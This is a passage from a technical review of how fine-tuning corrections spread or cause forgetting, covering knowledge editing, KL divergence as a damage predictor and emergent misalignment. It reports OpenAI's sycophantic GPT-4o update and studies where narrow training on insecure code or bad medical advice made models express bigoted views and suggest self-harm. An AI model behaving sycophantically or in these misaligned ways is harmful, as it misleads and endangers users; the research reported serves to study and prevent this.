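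A developer can also include negative flips in the constrained problem. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* describes an update that improves the model while keeping the negative flip rate at zero or below a limit. The flip count is hard to train on directly because a small change to the weights usually doesn't change it. The researchers instead trained the new model partly to imitate the old one's outputs, which again penalizes changes in the outputs.

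*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits flips directly. Its method, ReFrain, teaches a visual question-answering model to abstain when a question has no answer. It can only keep the model's original answer or replace it with an abstention, so it can lose a correct answer but can't introduce a new wrong one. The researchers set the threshold for abstaining by measuring how many correct answers the model loses on held-out images.

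The reliability of such a limit depends on the sample used to test it. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no negative flips, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

### When other answers ought to change

All these tests depend on someone knowing which answers should stay the same. Hase and colleagues object that a new fact has consequences for other facts. Their example is an edit that makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots. A locality test might require the model to keep answering that Obama is American and Trudeau is Canadian, but after the edit a consistent model would have to change at least one of those answers.

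In AGM theory (after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson), the classic account of belief revision, an agent whose beliefs conflict with new information should give up the beliefs that explain and inform the least. This resembles the search for the smallest correction, but the size of the change depends on how valuable each belief is. David Lewis proposed choosing between possibilities by asking which possible world is most similar to the actual one. That works in some cases, but if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, many other addresses would be about equally plausible. Hase and colleagues point out that denying almost any fact opens up several possibilities in this way.

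To measure the problem, they built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right amount of change. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from a database of facts, and made some facts depend on others. A person's occupation, for example, depended partly on where the person had studied. They trained a small language model on the sentences and gave the same data to a Bayesian model, which updates its probabilities in the ideal way. For occupations, the ideal probability is

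p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school), added up over all schools.

Suppose 10% of one school's graduates become politicians and 70% of another's do. If an edit changes a model's belief about where someone studied from the first school to the second, with 95% certainty, the model's probability that they are a politician should rise from 10% to 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 10% = 67%. Leaving it at 10% would be a mistake, even though the edit wasn't about politics.

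Hase and colleagues then edited the language model with rank-1 LoRA and compared the edited model with the Bayesian model. The table covers edits that should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, such as one about the person's occupation.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy on the dependent fact | 0.97 | 0.01 |
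| Average error in the dependent fact's probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on the edited relation for other people | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The edits had almost perfect efficacy and hardly changed the model's answers about other people, but they almost never produced the right consequences. A locality test that treated a person's occupation as outside the edit's scope might have rewarded this failure, since the easiest way to pass is to keep the old occupation.

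The language model had only 83 million parameters, and its probabilities were often wrong before any edit. It also hadn't learned what words like "not" and "or" meant in its training sentences. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might more reliably update what follows from an edit.

A supporter of behavioral tests could reply that the scope should include consequences, each with its own desired result. This works in the artificial world, and it improves on an ordinary KL penalty, which would count the improvement from 10% to 67% as damage. Outside such a world, somebody has to supply the desired results. If biologists discover that a new species is a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about how much. Models can also express uncertainty in two ways. A model might assign "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80% as the name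 of an album, or it might always answer with that name and add that it is 80% sure. An edit could correct one of these without changing the other.

### Rules and moral judgments

Developers often want to correct a model's behavior rather than a single fact. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) adapted the tests used for facts to this purpose in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B had to learn an action that was appropriate only in certain contexts. The negative controls were similar prompts on which the model should not take the action.

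When LoRA changed all the layers, the model learned the action with 94.0% accuracy and correctly withheld it on 89.6% of the negative controls, which were cases that didn't call for it. Changing only some late layers taught the action almost as well, at 93.1%, but the model withheld it on only about 64% of the controls. A test of efficacy alone would have found little difference between the two methods. A model that never acted would pass every negative control, so the researchers also checked cases that called for the action and found that their models wrongly withheld it in 6.1% of them.

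Moral judgments make the scope harder to define. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) edited the words that GPT2-XL, an older model, associates with various actions. One edit replaces "dishonesty" with "creativity" as the word for what cheating on an exam illustrates. As with CounterFact, the new judgments are deliberately odd to make the test demanding. The table gives average results for 1,200 edits, drawn equally from four schools of ethics.

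| | Edited prompt | Reworded action | Reworded verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

ROME ties each edit to a subject, and here the subject was the action. The edits therefore still worked fairly well when "demonstrates" became "showcases", but usually failed when "cheating" became "committing academic dishonesty". A developer who tested only the original wording would have thought ROME and LoRA equally good.

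The standard locality test gave every method the same score, so Ripa and Davies measured how much the probability of a judgment changed on neighboring prompts. The average change was below 0.003 for every method. That could mean there was very little spillover, or that the original word was already improbable and had little room to fall. Ripa and Davies say that their locality prompts and metric are limited. It is also unclear which judgments should stay the same. Someone who came to see cheating on an exam as creative might reasonably change their mind about copying homework too.

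### A flaw missing from the tests

When OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it was already testing models before release on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm from malicious users, but they also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experts also tried out each model. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not turned this work into a test that a model had to pass before release.

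Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good results from its evaluations and user trial. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and later said that the release was the wrong decision. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

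The trial measured something people care about, whether they liked the answers, but flattery can score well on that measure. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with the model change over time. The update's new reward also came from users' ratings, so the trial partly repeated the bias that had helped cause the flaw.

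OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behavior or personality problems, even when trials look good and the evidence is only qualitative. The new tests should catch the same flaw next time, but the company concedes that evaluations can't catch everything.

Measuring KL divergence on everyday conversations would not have required anyone to think of sycophancy in advance, and it might have shown that the update was less subtle than OpenAI expected. But it couldn't have shown whether the change was for the worse. OpenAI was trying to improve the model's default personality, so some divergence was intentional, and someone would still have had to read the answers to judge whether they were worse.

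## Which measure predicts damage to other abilities?

A developer can't test everything a model can do. It would be very useful to have a single number that predicted how much fine-tuning had damaged a model's other abilities, especially if it required no data about those abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues propose using the forward KL between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on prompts from the new task.

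### Equal gains, unequal losses

The researchers first compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning. In each of three experiments, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, learned one new task: mathematics, chemistry questions or calling software tools. Both methods used the same prompts. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT examples were answers written by stronger models, kept only if they were correct. The reinforcement learning used GRPO without a KL penalty, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. In a fourth experiment, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters learned to pick up a can, and they checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

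Comparing one run of each method would be unfair, because a run that learns less usually forgets less. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new-task and old-benchmark accuracy. As accuracy on the new task rose, models trained with reinforcement learning kept almost all their accuracy on the old benchmarks. SFT models lost much more, and in mathematics even small gains came with substantial losses. Larger models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also lost accuracy on the old benchmarks as SFT improved their chemistry.

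Unlike SFT, GRPO trains the model on its own answers, including wrong ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tested one method that uses only the model's own correct answers and another that uses correct and incorrect answers from outside sources. The first caused about as little forgetting as GRPO and the second about as much as SFT, so learning from its own answers, rather than from wrong ones, protected the model.

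### The comparison of predictors

Language models take too much compute to train hundreds of times, so the researchers compared possible predictors of forgetting in a much smaller, three-layer network. They first trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. For digits, the network only had to get the parity right, so any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

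This task, called ParityMNIST, has many perfect solutions at different distances from the original network. One set of SFT labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another used 0 or 4 at random for even digits and 1 or 5 at random for odd ones. Suppose the original network divides its probability equally among the five correct digits, as its first round of training encouraged. Both sets of labels would then teach it to get every parity right, but fitting the first perfectly takes a reverse KL of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, while fitting the second takes ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats.

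The researchers collected about 500 results for each of five training methods, including checkpoints from partway through training. For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve to the results. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
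| Weight distance, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight distance, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight distance, L1 | 0.34 |

The two directions of KL predicted damage almost equally well, and both clearly beat the measures based on weights and activations, partly because the same KL curve fitted every training method. Activation change followed a different curve for each method, so it might be more useful to a developer who always trains the same way.

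The result for Fisher-weighted distance is surprising because Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, so the measure included information that KL on the new task lacked. For small changes, it should approximate KL on the old task, which ought to be closely related to forgetting. But that approximation can be very poor when behavior changes a lot, as it does in many of these runs.

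The table has no entry for the distance between raw scores, because its L2 row compares probabilities. It also gives no R² for the number of changed weights or the rank of the change. The sparsity of the weight changes had turned out to come from rounding, and every method produced changes of full rank.

More importantly, the whole table comes from one tiny network that learned one task and forgot another. For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report only KL's fit, an R² of 0.71. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. The relationship is still strong, but it doesn't show that KL would beat the other measures by a similar margin in a language model.

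Another result suggests that internal changes can be informative there. The researchers checked which random Wikipedia paragraphs each language model represented as similar to one another. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities as the original model, models trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and SFT models scored 0.56. This measure, unlike the activation distances in the table, ignores changes that leave the relations between inputs intact.

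### Training on the nearest correct labels

A correlation doesn't show that a smaller KL causes less forgetting. Reinforcement learning might protect old abilities for some other reason and also happen to produce a small KL. To test this, the researchers used SFT to target a small KL directly.

For each digit image, they calculated the perfectly accurate distribution nearest to the original network's, called it the oracle distribution, and drew SFT labels from it. Their formula minimizes forward KL, which is infinite here because a perfectly accurate distribution assigns zero probability to the wrong digits. If we leave out the wrong digits, both directions of KL are minimized by the original distribution conditioned on giving a correct digit.

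Networks trained on these labels had the best trade-off, and forgot less than those trained with reinforcement learning. In a related test, SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's accuracy on both tasks. So, at least in this setting, the answers used for training mattered more than the algorithm.

The experiment is good evidence that avoidable changes cause forgetting, but it is an unusually easy case. The first round of training had used labels drawn at random from the five correct digits, so to match the oracle labels, the network only had to keep doing roughly what it already did and make fewer mistakes. That would keep changes small by almost any measure, including weight distance. Correcting a flaw usually requires changing behavior considerably on some prompts, even when the change is as small as possible.

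### What later studies found

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU), and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT again caused much more forgetting. For instance, when Llama-3.1-8B was trained on MMLU, SFT raised MMLU accuracy by 11.1 points but lowered accuracy on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised MMLU accuracy by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

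Forward KL correlated less strongly with forgetting, at 0.52, so a straight-line fit accounts for only 27% of the variation in forgetting. The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. "Self-SFT" means SFT on correct answers written by the original model. Each loss is the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

| | Instructions: KL | Loss | MMLU: KL | Loss | Countdown: KL | Loss |
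|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Self-SFT | 25.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| SFT | 47.8 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |

KL is far larger for Countdown than for the other tasks, without a corresponding difference in forgetting. GRPO on Countdown produced a KL of 34.9 and 0.9 points of forgetting, while Self-SFT on MMLU produced a KL of only 3.0 and 14.0 points of forgetting. The overall correlation between KL and forgetting combines tasks with these different scales. Calculated separately for each new task from the published figures for this model and Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both Countdown and MMLU.

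Those higher figures are largely due to GRPO, which had both the smallest KL and the smallest loss in every comparison. Comparing the two kinds of SFT is a harder test. Across the two models and three tasks, the version with the larger KL forgot more in only two of six cases. KL on the new task distinguished reinforcement learning from SFT well, but it didn't help in choosing between two SFT datasets.

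In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) studied something closer to correcting a model's knowledge. They trained chat models on biomedical texts or on invented news stories that contradicted what the models knew. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news stories raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score on questions about them from 15.5% to 40.9%, but lowered its score on hard mathematics from 49.9% to 24.5%.

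They then calculated the correlation between KL on the training documents and forgetting, for two models, two sets of documents and two old abilities. For the news stories, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. For the biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, the lowest being −0.55. Each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to be above 0.81 or below −0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none is. The results don't support KL as a predictor here, but they are too noisy to refute it.

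The relationship may be weaker with this kind of training, because a model that learns new facts has to assign different probabilities to text about them. A larger KL on the documents can simply mean that the model learned more. On ParityMNIST, by contrast, most of the KL was avoidable.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested a very different training method. An evolution strategy copies a model, adds random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scores the copies on the task. It then moves the original model's weights toward those of the copies that scored well. They used 30 copies to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct the Countdown task, and tested for forgetting on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday common sense.

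With the evolution strategy, the model had learned nearly all it would after about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best. KL and forgetting rose together during this training. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable over an even wider range of KL values. The same KL could therefore accompany clear damage with one method and almost none with the other, so Abdi and colleagues call KL a less reliable indicator across the two. Weight distance did distinguish them, since after 500 steps the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. This is only one model and one old benchmark, but here weight distance, the measure that did worst on ParityMNIST, would have been the better warning of damage.

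### Predicting damage and preventing it

Even if KL on the new task predicts forgetting, penalizing KL may not be a good way to prevent it. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with and without a KL penalty and found similar gains and losses, except when Llama models learned instruction following. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty to fine-tuning on the news stories. With Qwen-2.5-3B, the penalty almost eliminated the loss in mathematics, but the model also learned less of the news. With Llama-3.1-8B, it made the loss in instruction following slightly worse.

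Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that the usual penalty is measured on the wrong prompts. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
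|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| CPO, their method | 69.7 | 67.3 |

Reinforcement learning did cause forgetting, though GRPO caused only about half as much as SFT. The KL penalty helped in this case, but Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit across three model sizes, and it always reduced learning. They prove a version of the Pinsker bound in which KL on the *old* tasks' prompts limits the loss on those tasks. KL on the current task's prompts guarantees this only if the tasks are similar.

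Continual policy optimization (CPO) is designed to limit KL on old tasks without storing their data. After each task, CPO marks the weights that moved most, on the assumption that they matter most to the task just learned. During later tasks, it penalizes the sum of absolute changes to the marked weights. When the researchers marked the same number of weights at random, final accuracy was only 56.2%. So a penalty on weight distance can protect old abilities well if it applies to the right weights, even though total weight distance predicts damage to them poorly.

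### Why new prompts can say anything about old ones

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the mechanism by which a large change on a new task disrupts old ones. They did find that individual training steps with a larger KL change on digits tended to move the weights more directly toward higher loss on clothing. The Fisher approximation suggests when to expect this. For a small weight change Δ,

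KL on the new task ≈ ½ΔᵀF_newΔ

KL on the old task ≈ ½ΔᵀF_oldΔ.

Both lines contain the same Δ. If the two tasks rely on the weights in similar ways, a change that is large for one will be large for the other. But the first line doesn't limit how much the weights that matter only for the old task can change.

Suppose a linear model has two weights and normally distributed noise with variance 1. The new task has one input, (1, 0), and the old task has one input, (1, 1). The correction has to raise the output for the new input by 1. Because the noise variance is 1, KL is half the squared change in the output.

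| Weight change | KL on the new task | KL on the old task |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 0.5 | 4.5 |

All three changes look identical on the new task. Plain gradient descent can make only the first, because each step moves the weights along the new task's input. If the developer stops training at different points, old-task KL will always equal new-task KL, so new-task KL will predict it perfectly. The overlap between tasks that causes this also makes spillover unavoidable in the theorem by Awasthi and colleagues.

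An evolution strategy also adds noise to the second weight, and training doesn't remove it because it has no effect on the new task's score. That could explain why a given KL came with more forgetting in the experiment by Abdi and colleagues. The example also suggests why comparisons between new tasks were poor. If the new input were (1, −1), gradient descent would change only the new task's output, and KL on the new task would predict nothing about the old one. The relationship between the two divergences depends on the pair of tasks, and a developer can't determine it from the new task alone.

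### Old and new behavior in one mixture

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan study a mixture model in which the effect of overlap between old and new behavior can be stated exactly. Each behavior is a bell curve, and w is again the weight of the old one. The model can forget in two ways. The old curve can lose its weight, so the model stops producing the old behavior, or it can keep its weight but move away from its correct position.

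SFT on new data alone causes the first kind of forgetting. For each training example, we can ask how likely it is to have come from the old curve. Let s be the average of that probability over the new data. If training follows the gradient, the log-odds of w change at the rate

s − w.

When the curves are far apart, s is close to zero, so w keeps falling. The old curve may be perfectly accurate, but the training data don't reward the model for using it.

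Reverse KL toward a target that includes the old behavior prevents this collapse, as an earlier section explained. It also puts little pressure on the old curve to move. Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and the old one is already in the right place. The gradient with respect to its center is

w(εd − ε\*d\*),

where d and d\* are the distances from the old curve to the new one in the model and in the target. The factors ε and ε\* are the average probabilities, for outputs from the old curve, of having come from the new curve instead, again in the model and in the target. Only this confusion between old and new behavior can move the old curve. For a distance of δ, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that

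ε ≤ ½√((1 − w)/w) × exp(−δ²/8).

With equal weights, the limit is 0.30 at a distance of 2, 0.068 at a distance of 4, and 0.006 at a distance of 6. Learning a new behavior should therefore disturb the old ones very little if it is very different from them, but may disturb them a lot if it is similar.

The theory also helps explain why forward KL could be a good predictor. Forward KL is especially sensitive to the loss of common answers, which is what happens when w collapses. But the mixture in the theory has no prompts, so the theory applies to a language model only if losing an old behavior on new-task prompts means losing it on old-task prompts too. A model that can tell the two kinds of prompts apart might keep the behavior on old-task prompts.

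It also assumes that the target contains the old behavior and that training sees enough of it. If old behavior makes up 5% of a model's outputs, a batch of 32 samples will contain none of it 19% of the time, and that step will act like training on new data alone. Drawing a tenth of the samples from stored old examples reduces the chance to 0.7%. The researchers show how to weight the samples so that adding stored examples doesn't change the objective.

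Reverse KL doesn't always protect old behavior either. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, it preserved the old curve when the new curve started fairly near its target. As they increased that distance from 4 to 6, the old behavior began to degrade too. When a single curve had to represent both the old and new behavior, reverse KL lost slightly more of the old behavior than forward KL did.

### From learning a task to removing a flaw

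Nearly all this evidence comes from teaching models something new. For a correction, the prompts that trigger the flaw take the place of the new task. Removing the flaw requires some reverse KL on those prompts, and the oracle experiment suggests that the concern is any KL beyond that minimum. A correction that refuses every dosage question, with its 3 unnecessary nats, should therefore do more damage elsewhere than one that keeps the original model's safe answers. Comparing the KL of corrections to two different flaws makes much less sense, because the corrections differ in how much KL is unavoidable and in how much they overlap with other abilities.

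KL on the flawed prompts can also miss damage completely, as it did with Correction B's extra refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task because nobody can list all of a model's earlier tasks. A developer correcting a chat model usually has a large sample of ordinary prompts and can measure forward KL on those. Rare prompts are still a problem, but the sample doesn't have to include every task to be more informative than the flawed prompts alone.

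The advantage of learning from the model's own answers should carry over to corrections where the original model sometimes behaves well. For example, a model that gives safe dosage advice 20% of the time produces plenty of good answers to reinforce. But if a model always names last year's record holder, the developer has to supply the new fact. This kind of correction resembles the document training of Padmanabhan and colleagues, where the evidence for KL as a predictor is weakest.

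That study also found that, across seven benchmarks, fine-tuning on the news stories did the most damage to the abilities that had improved most between the base model and the chat model, such as following instructions, mathematics and programming. The correlation was 0.83 to 0.98 for three of the four models and 0.56 for the fourth. Much of a chat model's safety training happens at the same late stage, so refusals may be fragile too, but none of the benchmarks measured them.

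Training can damage a model's conversation more than benchmark scores show. Chen and colleagues had a judge compare Llama-3.1-8B's replies to ordinary requests with GPT-4's. The original model won 41.6% of the comparisons. It won none after SFT on Countdown puzzles and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles. A developer who corrects a chat model with SFT should therefore read some of its everyday replies, even if the KL on the corrected prompts is small.

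## Does the correction reach the whole flaw and no further?

Besides causing forgetting, fine-tuning can make a model apply what it has learned far beyond the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also expressed racist and sexist views and sometimes suggested self-harm to people asking about everyday life. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to Kaczér and colleagues, even training on unpopular aesthetic preferences can cause it.

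The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes incoherent answers.

Training a model only on bad medical advice resembles a correction in that it should change behavior on one kind of prompt and leave the rest alone. Its scope is unusually clear, because any harmful answer about another subject is spillover.

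### A narrow solution and a broad one

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* why training doesn't teach only the narrow task. In their preliminary results, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data didn't produce a model that gave bad medical advice without being broadly misaligned. The model still became broadly misaligned when one sixth of the examples were bad medical advice. When the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model gave such advice less than 5% of the time.

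A KL penalty did separate the bad medical advice from the general misalignment. The researchers used GPT-4o to turn each medical example into a parallel one about another subject, such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. They then trained the model to minimize the usual loss on the bad medical advice plus the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the parallel examples. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. This let the researchers compare two models that had learned the same task.

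| | Broad solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice on medical questions | about 60% | up to 65% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | about 40% | 0% |
| Loss on the bad medical advice | lower | higher |
| Size of the weight change that fits best | usually smaller | usually larger |
| KL from the original model | about twice as large | about half as large |

The broad solution would usually be the smaller change by weight distance, but the narrow one is smaller by KL and tested behavior. The narrow solution's lower KL on general questions is unsurprising, since training penalized KL on similar prompts. But it also had about half the broad solution's KL on medical questions, where there was no penalty. That difference may be partly because the broad solution fitted the bad advice more closely.

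In the theorem by Awasthi and colleagues, overlap between inputs makes even a small weight change spread. A linear model that describes each question with two numbers shows how that could happen here. The first number is 2 for every question, because questions have a lot in common, and the second is 1 for medical questions and 0 for the rest. Training has to raise a "bad advice" score by 1 on medical questions.

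| Weight change | Length | Change on medical questions, (2, 1) | Change on general questions, (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.45 | 1 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shortest change mostly uses what all the questions share, so it raises the score on general questions almost as much as on medical ones. The narrow change uses only the medical feature but is more than twice as long.

In this example the two changes fit the training data equally well, so it doesn't explain why the broad solution also had a lower loss. One possible reason is that a narrow model has to recognize a medical question before it misbehaves, and the loss punishes rare failures heavily. Suppose a broad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6 on 95% of medical questions, but it fails to recognize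 the other 5%, where the probability is 0.001. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.57, but so is its average loss:

0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 6.91 ≈ 0.83.

Language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so this explanation leaves it unclear why they would miss one in twenty. A more important reason may be that "give harmful answers" is a simpler rule to learn than "give harmful answers if the question is medical".

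The narrow solution was also less stable. When the researchers mixed random noise into the learned weight changes, the narrow solution's loss rose faster. When they continued training without the KL penalty, the narrow models became broadly misaligned. A developer who uses a penalty to keep a correction narrow may therefore lose that narrowness if someone later trains the model on similar data without the penalty.

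Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to limit how far the effects of training spread. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the learning rate to push the model toward a different solution. They looked for a run with lower training loss than another but better alignment on general questions. The differences they found were small and shrank as they tested more answers. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as training loss fell. A developer could therefore reduce the spread by stopping early, but the model would also learn less of the intended behavior.

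### The prompts behind the penalty

Soligo and colleagues measured KL divergence on subjects they wanted to protect. Kaczér and colleagues measured it on the training data itself. Their loss was the usual one plus 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model. This penalizes the intended change along with any unintended one.

In the linear example, a penalty on medical questions doesn't favor either solution, because both raise the medical score by 1. If c is the change in that score, training minimizes (c − 1)² + λc², which gives c = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the shortest weight change raises the score by 0.5 on medical questions and 0.4 on general ones. The bad behavior is weaker on both, but the general increase is still 80% of the medical one.

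Kaczér and colleagues compared this penalty with four other approaches:

- LDIFS penalizes changes in internal activations, as described earlier. It also used the training data as reference inputs.
- Persona-vector steering starts by subtracting the model's average activations when it is told to be helpful from those when it is told to be evil. During training, the software adds this difference to the activations, so the weights have less need to move in that direction. After training, it stops adding it.
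- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant, and leaves this instruction out afterwards. The hope is that the model will connect the bad behavior with the instruction.
- Interleaving mixes in ordinary, harmless conversations, here equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data.

The researchers also tried a more selective kind of interleaving. They trained a few misaligned models on other data and calculated each conversation's loss under those models and under the original. They then chose conversations with a high value of

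(average loss of misaligned models − loss of original model) / (loss of original model + ε),

where ε is a small number that keeps the ratio from exploding. These are answers that a well-behaved model would readily give and a misaligned one would not. Many of them were refusals, which made the fine-tuned models less coherent, so the researchers filtered the refusals out.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, one dataset at a time. The table gives percentages averaged over the four datasets.

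| | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training subject | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| No safeguard | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL on the training data | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Random conversations | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
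| Selected conversations | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The KL penalty reduced misalignment by 92% on general questions and by 46% on the training subject. This is better than the linear example predicts, but the scoring may exaggerate the result. If the penalty weakened the behavior everywhere, it could lift most general answers above the cutoff of 30 and leave many answers on the training subject below it.

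Selected conversations look best if the aim is to stop misalignment and still teach the task, and Kaczér and colleagues recommend them. But they also made the model less coherent, which is a kind of spillover. The last column shows that 13.4% of its answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 1.1% for the original model and 1.3% with the KL penalty. A developer who wanted general behavior to stay the same in every respect might reasonably prefer the KL penalty, but would not notice this difference in coherence by testing only for misalignment.

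The results for medical advice are the closest match to the experiment by Soligo and colleagues. With KL on the training data, misaligned answers to general questions fell from 19.8% to 1.6%, but bad medical advice also fell, from 51.7% to 35.8%. With KL on other subjects, general misalignment fell from about 40% to zero, and the model gave as much bad medical advice as before. This suggests that the choice of reference inputs matters a lot, probably more than the version of KL. But the evidence is indirect because the two teams used different models, datasets and penalty strengths. Applying both penalties to one model would be a firmer test.

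The harmless tasks point in both directions. The KL penalty completely prevented the model from learning algebra with swapped operators, as mentioned earlier. But on questions in Faroese, which the original model always got wrong, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. When a smaller model learned school mathematics by reinforcement learning, a KL penalty lowered its final accuracy only from 90.7% to 87.7%. (Persona-vector steering did much worse there, at 66.0% or below, which was no better than no training at all.)

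The failure in algebra is also hard to explain by the penalty's formula. Let p be the probabilities of the next token in the training data. If both terms average over the same tokens and the penalty is forward KL, their sum is smallest at

π = (p + 0.1π₀) / 1.1,

a mixture of about 91% training data and 9% original model. A model that reached this optimum would have learned the task. The software may have given KL more weight than the formula suggests, for example by adding it up over tokens instead of averaging, or training may have failed to get near the optimum. Either way, the result is weak evidence that a KL penalty must prevent a model from learning unfamiliar behavior.

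The two teams' results conflict more directly on mixed-in data. Kaczér and colleagues largely prevented emergent misalignment by mixing in 5% ordinary conversations, while Soligo and colleagues still saw it when five sixths of the data was good advice. The type of data could explain the difference, since general conversations are probably more like the test questions than advice on a topic such as finance. But the models and training settings also differed, so this is only a guess.

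Unlearning can spread in a similar way. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) describes training two models, from the Mistral and Qwen families, to stop refusing requests about a single topic. The models also refused less in other areas. Unlearning refusals about safety, for instance, lowered refusals on requests involving bias. Training on a small retain set from the affected areas undid much of the damage. But to build such a set in advance, a developer has to know which areas will be affected.

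### Predicting where a change will spread

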